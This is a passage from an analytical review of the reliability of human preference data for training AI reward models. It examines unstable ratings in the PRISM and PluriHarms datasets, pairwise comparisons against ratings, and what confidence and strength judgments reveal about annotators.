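The tests work best together. A person with no opinion will probably fail all of them, so a changed answer after rewording does not by itself show that the wording caused the change. Stronger evidence is a person who gives one answer each time they see one wording and a different answer each time they see the other. To find this pattern, a designer has to show each person both wordings more than once.

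The effect of order also has to be measured separately. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the features and swapped the patients' sides each time a pair appeared, so that participants would not recognise it. This is sensible, but it means their instability figures combine the effects of time and layout. Someone who always chose the patient on the left would appear to be choosing at random.

A fourth test compares answers to different questions about the same value, such as several kidney pairs that each set waiting time against years gained. None of the four tests detects when people understand a question differently but answer it consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test even though their answers measure different things. To address this validity problem, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators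 about how they read the question or checking statistically for items that work differently in different groups.

### Identical replies, different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets to find out how common unstable ratings are. The first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains about 8,000 conversations between people around the world and 21 language models. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it.

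Ghafouri and colleagues took pairs of prompts from the same person that a program had scored as very similar in meaning (0.9 or above, where 1 means identical). They called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In their main count for PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. An appendix with the same similarity threshold reports 43,933 pairs and a rate of 55%, close to the 56% they report for the typical annotator. The larger pool may include different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

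A stricter test included only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. In one case, a participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts (such as a high score for a reply that just repeated the prompt) and one as a real but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, the same person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

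These proportions are weak evidence about how common non-attitudes are. All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so they cannot show what share of repeated ratings is unreliable. The classification also relied on judgment, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a plausible preference about the content. All 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up in that category. They take this as support for their scheme, but it follows almost directly from the rule. Every case had failed the same test, a repeat with identical wording, so the content separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical, political or moral content, and none was classified as a non-attitude.

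The PRISM interface could also explain some of the differing scores. After the opening turn, participants rated two replies from the same model in each turn, and the two could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a participant rated the same reply to a thank-you message 100 and 50. The reply mentions tips on investing money, so both copies probably came from one conversation, perhaps from one turn. In opening turns, participants rated up to four replies from different models together, and a greeting might deserve a higher score next to three poor replies than next to three good ones. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the slider started there, some of these scores may mean only that the participant hardly moved it.

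### Similar requests, different ratings

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from innocent to plainly dangerous, with most in between. Since everyone rated each prompt only once, the data contain no exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7, which gave seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of ratings.

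Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of the 673 comparisons, or 36%. This figure overstates inconsistency, because four of the seven prompt pairs differ in meaning, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt in each of them to score higher. By their classification, about 106 of the large differences went in the expected direction, so those participants had distinguished a worse request from a milder one. In 31 cases, or 8% of the ratings on these four pairs, the milder request scored more than 15 points higher than the worse one.

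The other three pairs are a better test of rewording, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. Here 70.8% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one of two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the other.

One of the three pairs consists of harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. Nearly everyone rated both questions close to zero, so there was little room for disagreement. Without that pair, the share of ratings more than 30 points apart rises from 16.7% to 23%.

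It is less clear whether the wording caused these differences. A similarity program selected the pairs, and one researcher then decided which were equivalent. Li and colleagues had asked a language model to write 11 versions of each original prompt, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same original. Some of the pairs judged equivalent may therefore be prompts that the model had written to differ in harmfulness. Participants rated one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other on average, which could mean that the wording misled them or that they saw a real difference. Without exact repeats, nobody knows how far apart two ratings of the same prompt would have been.

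Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded prompts. Average ratings shifted significantly for one pair but not for the other, and two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, which is the finding with the most direct consequences for training. It depends on a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how widely each person's ratings varied within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random selection.

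This ratio does not measure whether people give the same answer twice. Someone who rates everything about privacy at 90 will look very consistent, while someone who carefully distinguishes trivial privacy questions from serious ones will have widely spread ratings in that theme. Li and colleagues chose prompts at many levels of harm, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary.

Annotators in the more consistent half by this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the pooled ratings too permissive. But the link may be partly arithmetic, since ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary. If a person also gave some low ratings in other themes, dividing by their overall variation only partly corrects for this.

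The 18.6% itself is doubtful. In the simulation behind it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine the effects of two opposite filters. Votes of five people on borderline prompts are also easy to overturn, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many verdicts change by chance.

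It is also unknown whether the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of such filtering on reward models is an open question. If the less consistent annotators see more gradations of harm, removing them would make the data more consistent but less accurate.

### Could a better model of noise solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that statisticians already have tools for handling unreliable answers. A reward model can include a separate reliability for each annotator and a separate effect for each item. A Bradley-Terry model, for example, would give very little weight to answers from an annotator with a very low rationality coefficient. Someone who picks A three times out of four would be treated as weakly preferring A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference is often reasonable.

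They reply that different failures need different remedies. A designer should discard a non-attitude, treat a constructed preference with caution, and rewrite a question that people misunderstand. A single noise level for all three would hide these differences. They add that the errors in PluriHarms lean towards permissiveness, which ordinary noise models do not account for.

The first part of the reply is more convincing than the second, which rests on the doubtful ratio. Even so, a more elaborate model could include a term for wording or screen position. But if every annotator sees every case only once, in one wording, no model can separate the effect of the wording from the annotator's view of the case. Both sides therefore need datasets that deliberately repeat cases, which most preference datasets don't do.

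Inattention surely accounts for some of the changed answers, but the 404 people in the larger kidney study had passed all their attention checks and still changed up to 20% of their answers on the harder pairs. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio, so designers could not have used those traits to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

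Repeating items adds relatively little work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That many repeats is enough to identify most people who answer at random, but not to rank the others. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true self-agreement is 76% will usually score between 60% and 90%.

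### Why the two studies cannot rank the formats

The kidney participants chose between two patients, while the PRISM and PluriHarms participants gave ratings. The similarity between the 10% to 18% of choices that changed and the 16.7% of ratings that moved by more than 30 points does not show that the two formats are about equally reliable. A choice either changes or stays the same, but a rating can move by any amount, so the share of ratings that counts as inconsistent depends on the researcher's cutoff. With a cutoff of 15 points instead of 30, the share for the equivalent prompts would be 29%.

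A person's rating can change without changing the preference it implies. The person who rated the Kanye West reply 87 and then 54 would have preferred it both times to a reply rated 30, but the preference would have reversed if the alternative had been rated 70. Even a four-point drop, from 52 to 48, would reverse a preference over a reply rated 50.

The people and the cases also differ. Boerstler and colleagues wrote kidney pairs with an explicit conflict and deliberately repeated them. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and many of the exact repeats were small talk. PluriHarms raters judged requests to an AI system, and the "repeats" were different texts. Any gap between the results could come from the topic, the participants or the way the researchers found the repeats. To isolate the effect of format, researchers have to give the same people the same cases in both formats, as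 a few experiments on language-model replies have done.

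## Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

People usually agree a little more when they compare two options than when they rate each one separately. This advantage varies widely between studies, and it nearly disappears in one that used the kind of replies reward models are trained on. The same person can also favour different options in the two formats, and these reversals are not always random mistakes.

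### The case for comparisons

People use rating scales differently. One annotator saves the top score for perfect replies while another gives it freely, so a 4 from the first may be higher praise than a 5 from the second. An average of their scores reflects the raters' habits as well as the reply's quality. Comparisons avoid this because two annotators can both prefer reply A without agreeing on what score it deserves.

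Even experts can differ a great deal in these habits. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score paintings from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s among each specialist's scores ranged from 10% to 81%. The specialists worked in three panels with different paintings, but each panel's set included good, medium and poor ones, so the paintings probably don't account for most of these differences.

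The obvious argument for ratings is that subtracting one option's rating from another's shows which is better and by how much. If subtraction were as accurate as a direct comparison, ratings would provide everything that comparisons do and more.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested this on crowdworkers. In each of seven tasks, 100 people either compared items or gave each item a number. Five of the tasks had correct answers, such as the area of a circle or the distance between two cities. Comparisons produced fewer errors in all five, with gaps ranging from 11 percentage points for circles (6% against 17%) to 2 points for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 42%). The other two tasks were matters of judgment and were scored by how often people disagreed. Comparisons led to less disagreement about the relevance of search results (31% against 35%) but slightly more about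 advertising taglines (44% against 42%). People finished the comparison version faster in every task.

The paper also showed mathematically that, once there are enough answers, adding more improves estimates from both formats at the same rate. The better format is therefore the one with less noise per answer, after allowing for the extra detail in a number. The experiments fit this result. With five people's answers, comparisons gave better estimates of distance and musical pitch, while numbers did very slightly better for spelling mistakes, where the two error rates were closest.

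### The same replies in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, made the same comparison with RLHF data. They took 720 items from a dataset Anthropic published, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies from a language model.

The annotators were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, who first had an hour of training. In the rating format, they saw one reply at a time and scored its quality from 1 to 5. In the comparison format, they saw both replies, chose A, B or neither, and said whether their choice was a little better or much better. Two annotators judged each item, each using both formats, at different times and in a different order. The instructions left "quality" undefined to encourage a variety of interpretations.

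Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 minus the average squared gap between two annotators' answers divided by the average squared gap between randomly paired answers. Squaring makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap. If ratings were spread evenly over five points, random pairs would have an average squared gap of 4, and a kappa of 0.48 would mean that the annotators' average squared gap was about 2.1.

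For comparisons, they combined choice and strength into a five-point scale from −2 (A is much better) to +2 (B is much better).

| Agreement between two annotators | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the full answers | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same verdict on which reply is better | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one annotator had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for which reply is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |

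The first row favours ratings, but it compares agreement about how good one reply is with agreement about how much better one reply is than another. The other rows convert each annotator's two ratings into a judgement of which reply is better, so both formats are measured on the same question. Comparisons then do slightly better on exact matches and kappa, while ratings produce fewer outright contradictions.

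Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produce better data. They give no margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance. Even so, the result is good for ratings, because a verdict based on two ratings contains the errors of both.

A person's ratings of two replies gave the same verdict as their direct comparison of those replies 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, the person had a preference in one format and none in the other, and in the remaining 12% they favoured opposite replies. Two different people making the same comparison agreed 59% of the time, so by this measure changing the format altered the verdict about as often as changing the person. But self-agreement was higher than agreement between people (0.50 versus 0.40) when measured by kappa, which gives partial credit when only one answer is "neither".

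The coarse scale may explain many of the partial mismatches, because someone who slightly prefers one reply can still rate both a 4. It cannot easily explain the 12% of opposite verdicts. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing.

But none of the annotators repeated a question in the same format, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed anyway. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, a person's two answers to the same controversial pair, given in the same format, matched only about 76% to 86% of the time. This kind of inconsistency probably accounts for a good part of the 40% of verdicts that didn't match across formats.

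### Which cases count as ambiguous

Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' answers were at least three points apart. About 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons were ambiguous, but mostly on different items. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical. Unrelated sets of about this size would overlap by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so the two formats agreed on which items were ambiguous only a little more than they would by chance.

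Annotators can disagree on ratings but agree on a comparison, or the reverse. If a strict annotator rates two replies 1 and 2, and a lenient one rates them 4 and 5, their ratings differ by three points on each reply, but both annotators consider the second reply better. Two other annotators might give similar ratings to both replies but strongly prefer opposite ones when they see them together.

Whether an item counts as ambiguous therefore depends partly on the format. If designers use disagreement to decide which cases to send to an expert or which to discard, they will select different cases with ratings than with comparisons. Discarding ambiguous items raised kappa to about 0.7 in both formats, but removing the largest disagreements necessarily raises agreement. A learner with conflicting objectives may need answers to the discarded cases.

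Dsouza and Kovatchev go further and argue that difficulty depends more on the experiment's design than on the items. Their data can't establish this because only two annotators judged each item. A large gap may be due to who happened to judge the item, and changing the annotators while keeping the format might also have changed which items they disagreed about.

### Experts who compared paintings

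The study of Chinese paintings gives comparisons a clearer advantage. Each specialist judged 50 paintings of one type, such as landscapes, on five aspects, including composition, brush technique and overall quality. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues gave them reference paintings to illustrate each score, which should have reduced differences in how they used the scale. After a two-day break, the specialists compared 612 pairs of the same paintings and could declare a tie.

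Zhao and colleagues turned each specialist's answers into a ranking and measured its Spearman correlation with the panel's consensus. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The five members of a panel also agreed with one another more on comparisons than on ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aspect. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective aspects, such as artistic conception.

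Part of the advantage of comparisons comes from their number. A specialist gave each painting one rating per aspect, but each painting appeared in about 24 of that specialist's comparisons, so one mistaken comparison mattered much less than one mistaken rating. A fairer test converts the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. All five specialists agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 29% when the verdicts came from ratings. Ties may explain some of the remaining gap. When someone sorts 50 paintings into five scores, at least 18% of all possible pairs must tie, even if they can see a difference between the paintings.

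The comparisons also took about 108 hours of the specialists' time, against 7 for the ratings. One specialist's comparisons took about seven hours on average and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's. Ratings from three specialists took about an hour and a half in total, and their combined ranking correlated at 0.91 with the panel's ranking from ratings. The second figure is raised by the fact that three people make up more of a five-person panel than one does, but ratings still seem the better choice when time is short and several experts are available.

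### Using ratings to fix the level

Comparisons alone would rank the best of 50 bad paintings first without showing that it was bad, so Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to determine the order and ratings to determine the level of quality.

They first chose up to six "anchor" paintings for each aspect and type of painting, picking those with ratings around 2, 3 or 4 on which the specialists' scores differed least. They then applied Elo, a system for ranking chess players, to the comparisons. Every painting starts with 1,500 points, and each comparison transfers points from the loser to the winner, more when the result is unexpected. After each pass through the comparisons, the anchors move 15% of the way back towards targets based on their ratings, with the targets for consecutive scores 400 points apart. After 150 passes, an S-shaped curve converts the points to a scale from 1 to 5.

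As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the process with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and by 0.28 without them. The result therefore depends little on the choice of formula, but the scores could still be wrong, because both methods used the same comparisons and anchors.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also combined formats, but they counted each annotator's comparison and pair of ratings as separate votes on the same question. Agreement hardly changed overall and fell for the items that had been clear. The anchor method avoids this by using each format for a different purpose. Where learned objectives disagree, a designer could similarly ask people to compare the conflicting behaviours and to rate a few others that nearly everyone finds acceptable or unacceptable.

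### Why the studies disagree

The specialists in painting had years of experience and written criteria for every score, while the students had an hour of training and no definition of quality. Comparisons remove differences in how people use a scale, but not in what they are judging. If one annotator judges replies by accuracy and another by kindness, they may disagree in either format.

The options also differed in how far apart they were in quality. The paintings ranged from good to poor, so many pairs were easy to compare. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people judged which of two captions fitted an image better, and two annotators agreed 95% of the time on average. The paper attributes this partly to the many pairs in which one caption was far better than the other.

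Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, made the task harder by choosing translation systems of similar quality. Professional translators judged the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

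| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better translation barely improved agreement, while marking errors side by side improved it more, especially for German. Song and colleagues also looked at errors that appeared in both translations of a sentence. Translators marked these shared errors the same way only 24% of the time when they saw the two Chinese-to-English versions separately, but 67% of the time when they saw them side by side. Much of the benefit of a comparison may therefore come from seeing both options together, whatever kind of answer the person then gives.

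Where learned objectives disagree, each option usually has something in its favour, and many people will find the two close in overall value. These cases are probably more like the similar translations than the paintings, so asking for comparisons will probably increase agreement only modestly.

### Preferences that reverse with the question

So far, a mismatch between formats has looked like a sign of error in at least one of them. Psychologists found a different explanation in experiments on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

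- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. 73% of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. If both answers came from a single underlying preference, people would ask more for the bet they had chosen.

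Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random mistakes could explain why students chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. In the model tested, each person has one true preference and sometimes reports the opposite, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. No combination of error rates fitted the results, and the closest version of the model predicted that reversals in both directions would be equally common. Students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not their price later contradicted their choice, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals either.

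The proposed explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the odds can influence them more. One participant said that his valuation of a bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

The reversals persisted when 14 students played for real money after careful instructions. Afterwards, the experimenters pressed 11 of them to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after learning how someone could exploit their answers to take their money, and two refused. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas.

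In earlier work by the same researchers, however, ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depended most on the odds, while prices depended most on the amounts. The gambling experiments therefore show that the form of an answer can change what people give weight to, but not that ratings and comparisons will conflict.

### Options seen together or alone

More direct evidence comes from research comparing joint evaluation, in which people see options together, with separate evaluation, in which they see them one at a time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White about a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when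 they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

That experiment changed two things at once, because people chose in one condition and rated in the other. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked all participants how much they would pay a programmer, and varied only whether they saw one candidate or both. One candidate had written 70 programs in a specialised language and had an average grade of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had a grade of 4.9. People who saw both offered more to the more experienced candidate ($33,200 against $31,200). People who saw only one offered more to the candidate with better grades ($32,700 against $26,800).

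Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot. Seeing 70 beside 10 showed them that it was, so they gave experience more weight.

Hsee's experiment with CD players supports this account. One model had better sound but held fewer discs, and its sound quality was given as a distortion figure that few people could interpret. When participants saw the models one at a time, they offered $212 for the one with better sound and $256 for the other. When they saw both together, they offered $228 for the one with better sound and $204 for the other. When Hsee told participants the usual range of distortion figures, they offered more for the better-sounding model whether they saw the models separately or together.

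The same thing could happen with the kidney patients. Most people don't know whether five years is a long wait for a kidney, but twenty extra years of life sounds impressive without any comparison. So years gained might influence people more when they rate the patients' claims one at a time than when they compare them directly. A learner choosing between "longest wait first" and "most years gained first" could reach different conclusions from the two formats, however many people answered. Telling raters the usual range of waiting times might reduce the difference.

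Neither way of showing options is always right. Separate evaluation can lead people to clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes above a set that contained the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. The preference reversed among people who saw both sets. But in the neighbours' dispute, neither settlement is better in every respect, and someone who accepts $600 after a comparison may still resent the neighbour's $800 later. People who use an AI system also usually see only one of its possible actions.

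Choices and ratings can conflict even when people see the options side by side, so the kind of answer matters as well as how the options are shown. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which everyone saw the same products together. People who had to choose one tended to favour cheaper, lower-quality products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven. People who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured more expensive products, such as a $179 Panasonic. Telling them the range of prices made no difference.

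A researcher can test whether a mismatch between formats is noise by checking its direction. Random errors on near-ties should produce reversals in both directions, but a change in what people give weight to should consistently favour one attribute. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not break down their 12% of opposite verdicts by direction. If the ratings had mostly favoured the friendlier reply and the comparisons the more accurate one, collecting more answers in either format would only have reduced the learner's uncertainty about that format's result.

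### What each format leaves out where objectives disagree

Someone who has to choose between two options cannot reject both. Suppose one learned objective would carry a cup of coffee above a laptop and another would carry it above a stack of important papers. A person who picks the papers may still find that route unacceptable, but a learner cannot detect this from the choice alone. As *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) puts it, "being 'better' is not always the same as being 'good'". Designers can add an answer for such cases. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs with the option "both are equally bad", and each used it for 18 to 30 pairs.

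Simple choices also leave out how much better one option is, which can matter more than how often it is better. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, gives the example of one action that always scores 0 and another that scores 1 nine times out of ten and −20 the tenth time. The second action averages −1.1 but wins 90% of comparisons between individual outcomes, so a system that learns only from those comparisons will learn to prefer it.

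Ratings would solve this problem only if the scale went low enough. On a five-point scale, a person might give the harmless outcome a 3, the slightly better one a 4 and the disaster a 1, the lowest rating available. The risky action would then average 3.7, still higher than the safe action's 3.

Ratings can also hide a small but decisive difference. For example, two long replies might differ in only one sentence, which expresses a doubt in the first reply but not in the second, while one of the system's objectives rewards honesty about uncertainty and the other rewards reassurance. An annotator who sees the replies separately may give both a 4, and those equal ratings provide no information about the only point on which the objectives disagree. An annotator who sees them side by side can easily spot the sentence that differs and judge the replies on it.

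A single overall score can understate serious differences. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of people to rate replies from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important, and another group to mark specific errors in the same replies. Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. If two objectives differ mainly in how much they value accuracy, overall ratings may therefore provide little evidence about which one people intend. Asking about accuracy directly would be more useful.

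Hosking and colleagues used a format that combines some of the advantages of both. They showed annotators two replies at a time but had them rate each one separately, because earlier research had found that people agreed most when they rated several outputs together. This format lets annotators mark both replies as bad and makes small differences easier to notice. But as the microwave experiment showed, people who rate options side by side can still favour a different option than people who have to choose one.

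## Do strength and confidence ratings identify the answers to trust?

A choice between two options doesn't show whether the person had a firm view or nearly picked the other one. Designers can find out by adding a question such as "How much better is it?" or "How sure are you?" Answers that people mark as strong or confident are probably more reliable than the rest, but only modestly, and the weaker answers still contain information that a learner needs where its objectives disagree.

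### Strength, confidence and repetition

Strength is how much better the person thinks one option is, and confidence is how sure they are of the choice. Both differ from the chance that the person will make that choice again. The Bradley-Terry model merges all three because it predicts choices from the difference in value alone. Someone certain that patient B had a slightly better claim to the kidney would choose B every time, and the model would infer a large difference in value.

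*Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people's confidence did not always match the consistency of their choices. In it, 33 people rated foods twice, chose between pairs of them, and said after each choice how confident they were. A choice counted as consistent if it went to the food with the higher average rating. A bigger gap between the two foods' ratings, the experiment's closest equivalent to strength, made people both more consistent and more confident. When a person's first and second ratings of the foods in a pair differed a lot, the choice was less consistent, but the person was just as confident. When both foods were appealing, the person was more confident but no more consistent.

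People's confidence about the value of each option may be a better guide to which answers to trust than their confidence about the choice. In *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know*, people's choices matched their earlier ratings better when they had been more confident about the value of both items.

Confidence can still predict whether someone will repeat a choice. Koriat (2012), in *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, asked 41 students about everyday preferences, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat. They answered the same questions five times in two sessions a week apart, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. On average, they repeated their first choice 97% of the time, and were more likely to do so if they had been confident at first. If their answers to a question varied, they were more confident when they made their usual choice.

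Koriat's explanation is that people recall a few considerations, choose the option that most of them favour, and feel confident if the considerations agree. Suppose that 70% of the considerations a person might recall favour B, and that they recall seven. At least six will favour B about a third of the time, but at least six will favour A only 0.4% of the time. A very confident answer will therefore rarely differ from the person's usual one. If this account is right, a question worded so that only one side comes to mind will produce confident answers for that side.

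Confidence may also make people stick to an answer. If so, asking them the same question again would be a poor way to check whether their confidence was justified. An experiment in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* raised people's confidence in a perception task without making them more accurate, and the people whose confidence rose most were the least likely to change their minds.

### The same comparisons three days later

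*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of strength ratings for language-model replies. Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply drew on stored information about them. They could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

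| First answer | Same side chosen again | Implied accuracy of one answer | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.85 | 0.38 bits |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |

The last two columns are an illustration of what such rates would mean, and the paper does not report them. They assume that a person's usual side reflects the objective they intend, that errors are independent, and that errors are equally likely in both directions. As in the kidney calculation, the agreement rate r follows from the accuracy a of a single answer:

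r = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving this for a gives (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2, which is about 0.85 for the strong answers and 0.71 for the weak ones. If the learner assigns equal probability to two objectives, a strong answer provides about three times as many bits of information as a weak one.

The formula assumes only two possible answers, but participants could also say "about the same", and a tie on the repeat question counts as a change. Someone who picked at random from the five options would choose the same side again only 40% of the time, and the formula has no solution for agreement below 50%. Counting ties as changes also penalizes weak answers more, because "slightly better" is one step from the middle of the scale and "much better" is two. If all 12 of the weak answers that changed had moved to the middle, none would have switched sides, and weak answers would indicate direction more reliably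 than the figure of 0.71 suggests.

The gap between 73.9% and 58.6% could be due to chance at this sample size. If both kinds of answer were equally repeatable, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six, and probably more often, since the answers came from only ten people.

The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, which the paper describes as approaching people's own consistency of 73.9% on the retest. But 73.9% is how often a person's two answers match, and either answer can be wrong. Under the assumptions above, a model that always predicted the person's usual side would match a single answer 85% of the time, so the reward model may have more room to improve than the comparison implies.

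### People use confidence scales differently

Economists often ask survey respondents how certain they are of their choices. *Choice certainty and deliberative thinking in discrete choice experiments* (Regier, Sicsic and Watson, 2019) analysed two such surveys. In one, 812 women in France chose between breast cancer screening programmes. In the other, 1,200 Canadians made choices about receiving genetic findings that a test had revealed by accident. Some choices were much harder than others, so an attentive person's certainty should have varied.

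People whose certainty was high on average but varied between choices took longer to answer, seldom relied on shortcuts and chose more consistently. Regier and colleagues argue that people who are certain every time are more likely to be answering quickly and without much thought. A system that gave the most weight to "very sure" answers would favour these people. Comparing each rating with the same person's other ratings avoids this, but provides no information about someone who always gives the same rating.

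*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) describes a way to adjust for differences between annotators. For each annotator, the method counts how often other people gave the same label at each confidence level. If an annotator's "very sure" labels match other people's no more often than their "fairly sure" labels do, both get similar weight. If there are fewer than three cases to count, the method uses the stated confidence unchanged.

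The adjustment is reasonable when disagreement means someone is wrong. It is less suitable for the kidney pair, where people with steady views disagreed with one another. Someone who was always sure that the kidney should go to the patient who had waited longest would often disagree with others, so the method would treat that person's confidence as inflated.

The usual test of confidence is calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This test needs a correct answer, which a personal preference doesn't have. Koriat instead asked students to predict which option most participants would choose, a question that does have a correct answer. The more confident predictions were more often right when most students predicted correctly, but more often wrong when most predicted wrongly. High confidence may therefore show that an answer is common, even when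 it is wrong.

People can also express confidence by setting odds. *Measuring subjective decision confidence* (Arts, Ong and Qiu) reports two experiments in which participants chose the probability of receiving a lottery rather than a sure payment. These probabilities correlated well with their confidence ratings. Odds would be harder to interpret in the kidney case, because someone who asked for a coin toss might have no view or might think it the fairest way to decide.

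### What soft labels add

A hard label records one answer, such as "truck", while a soft label assigns probabilities to several, such as 70% truck, 20% car and 10% anything else. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) collected soft labels from 248 people for 1,000 small photographs, most of which earlier annotators had disagreed about. Participants gave the most likely label and its probability, optionally did the same for a second label, and marked any labels that were definitely wrong.

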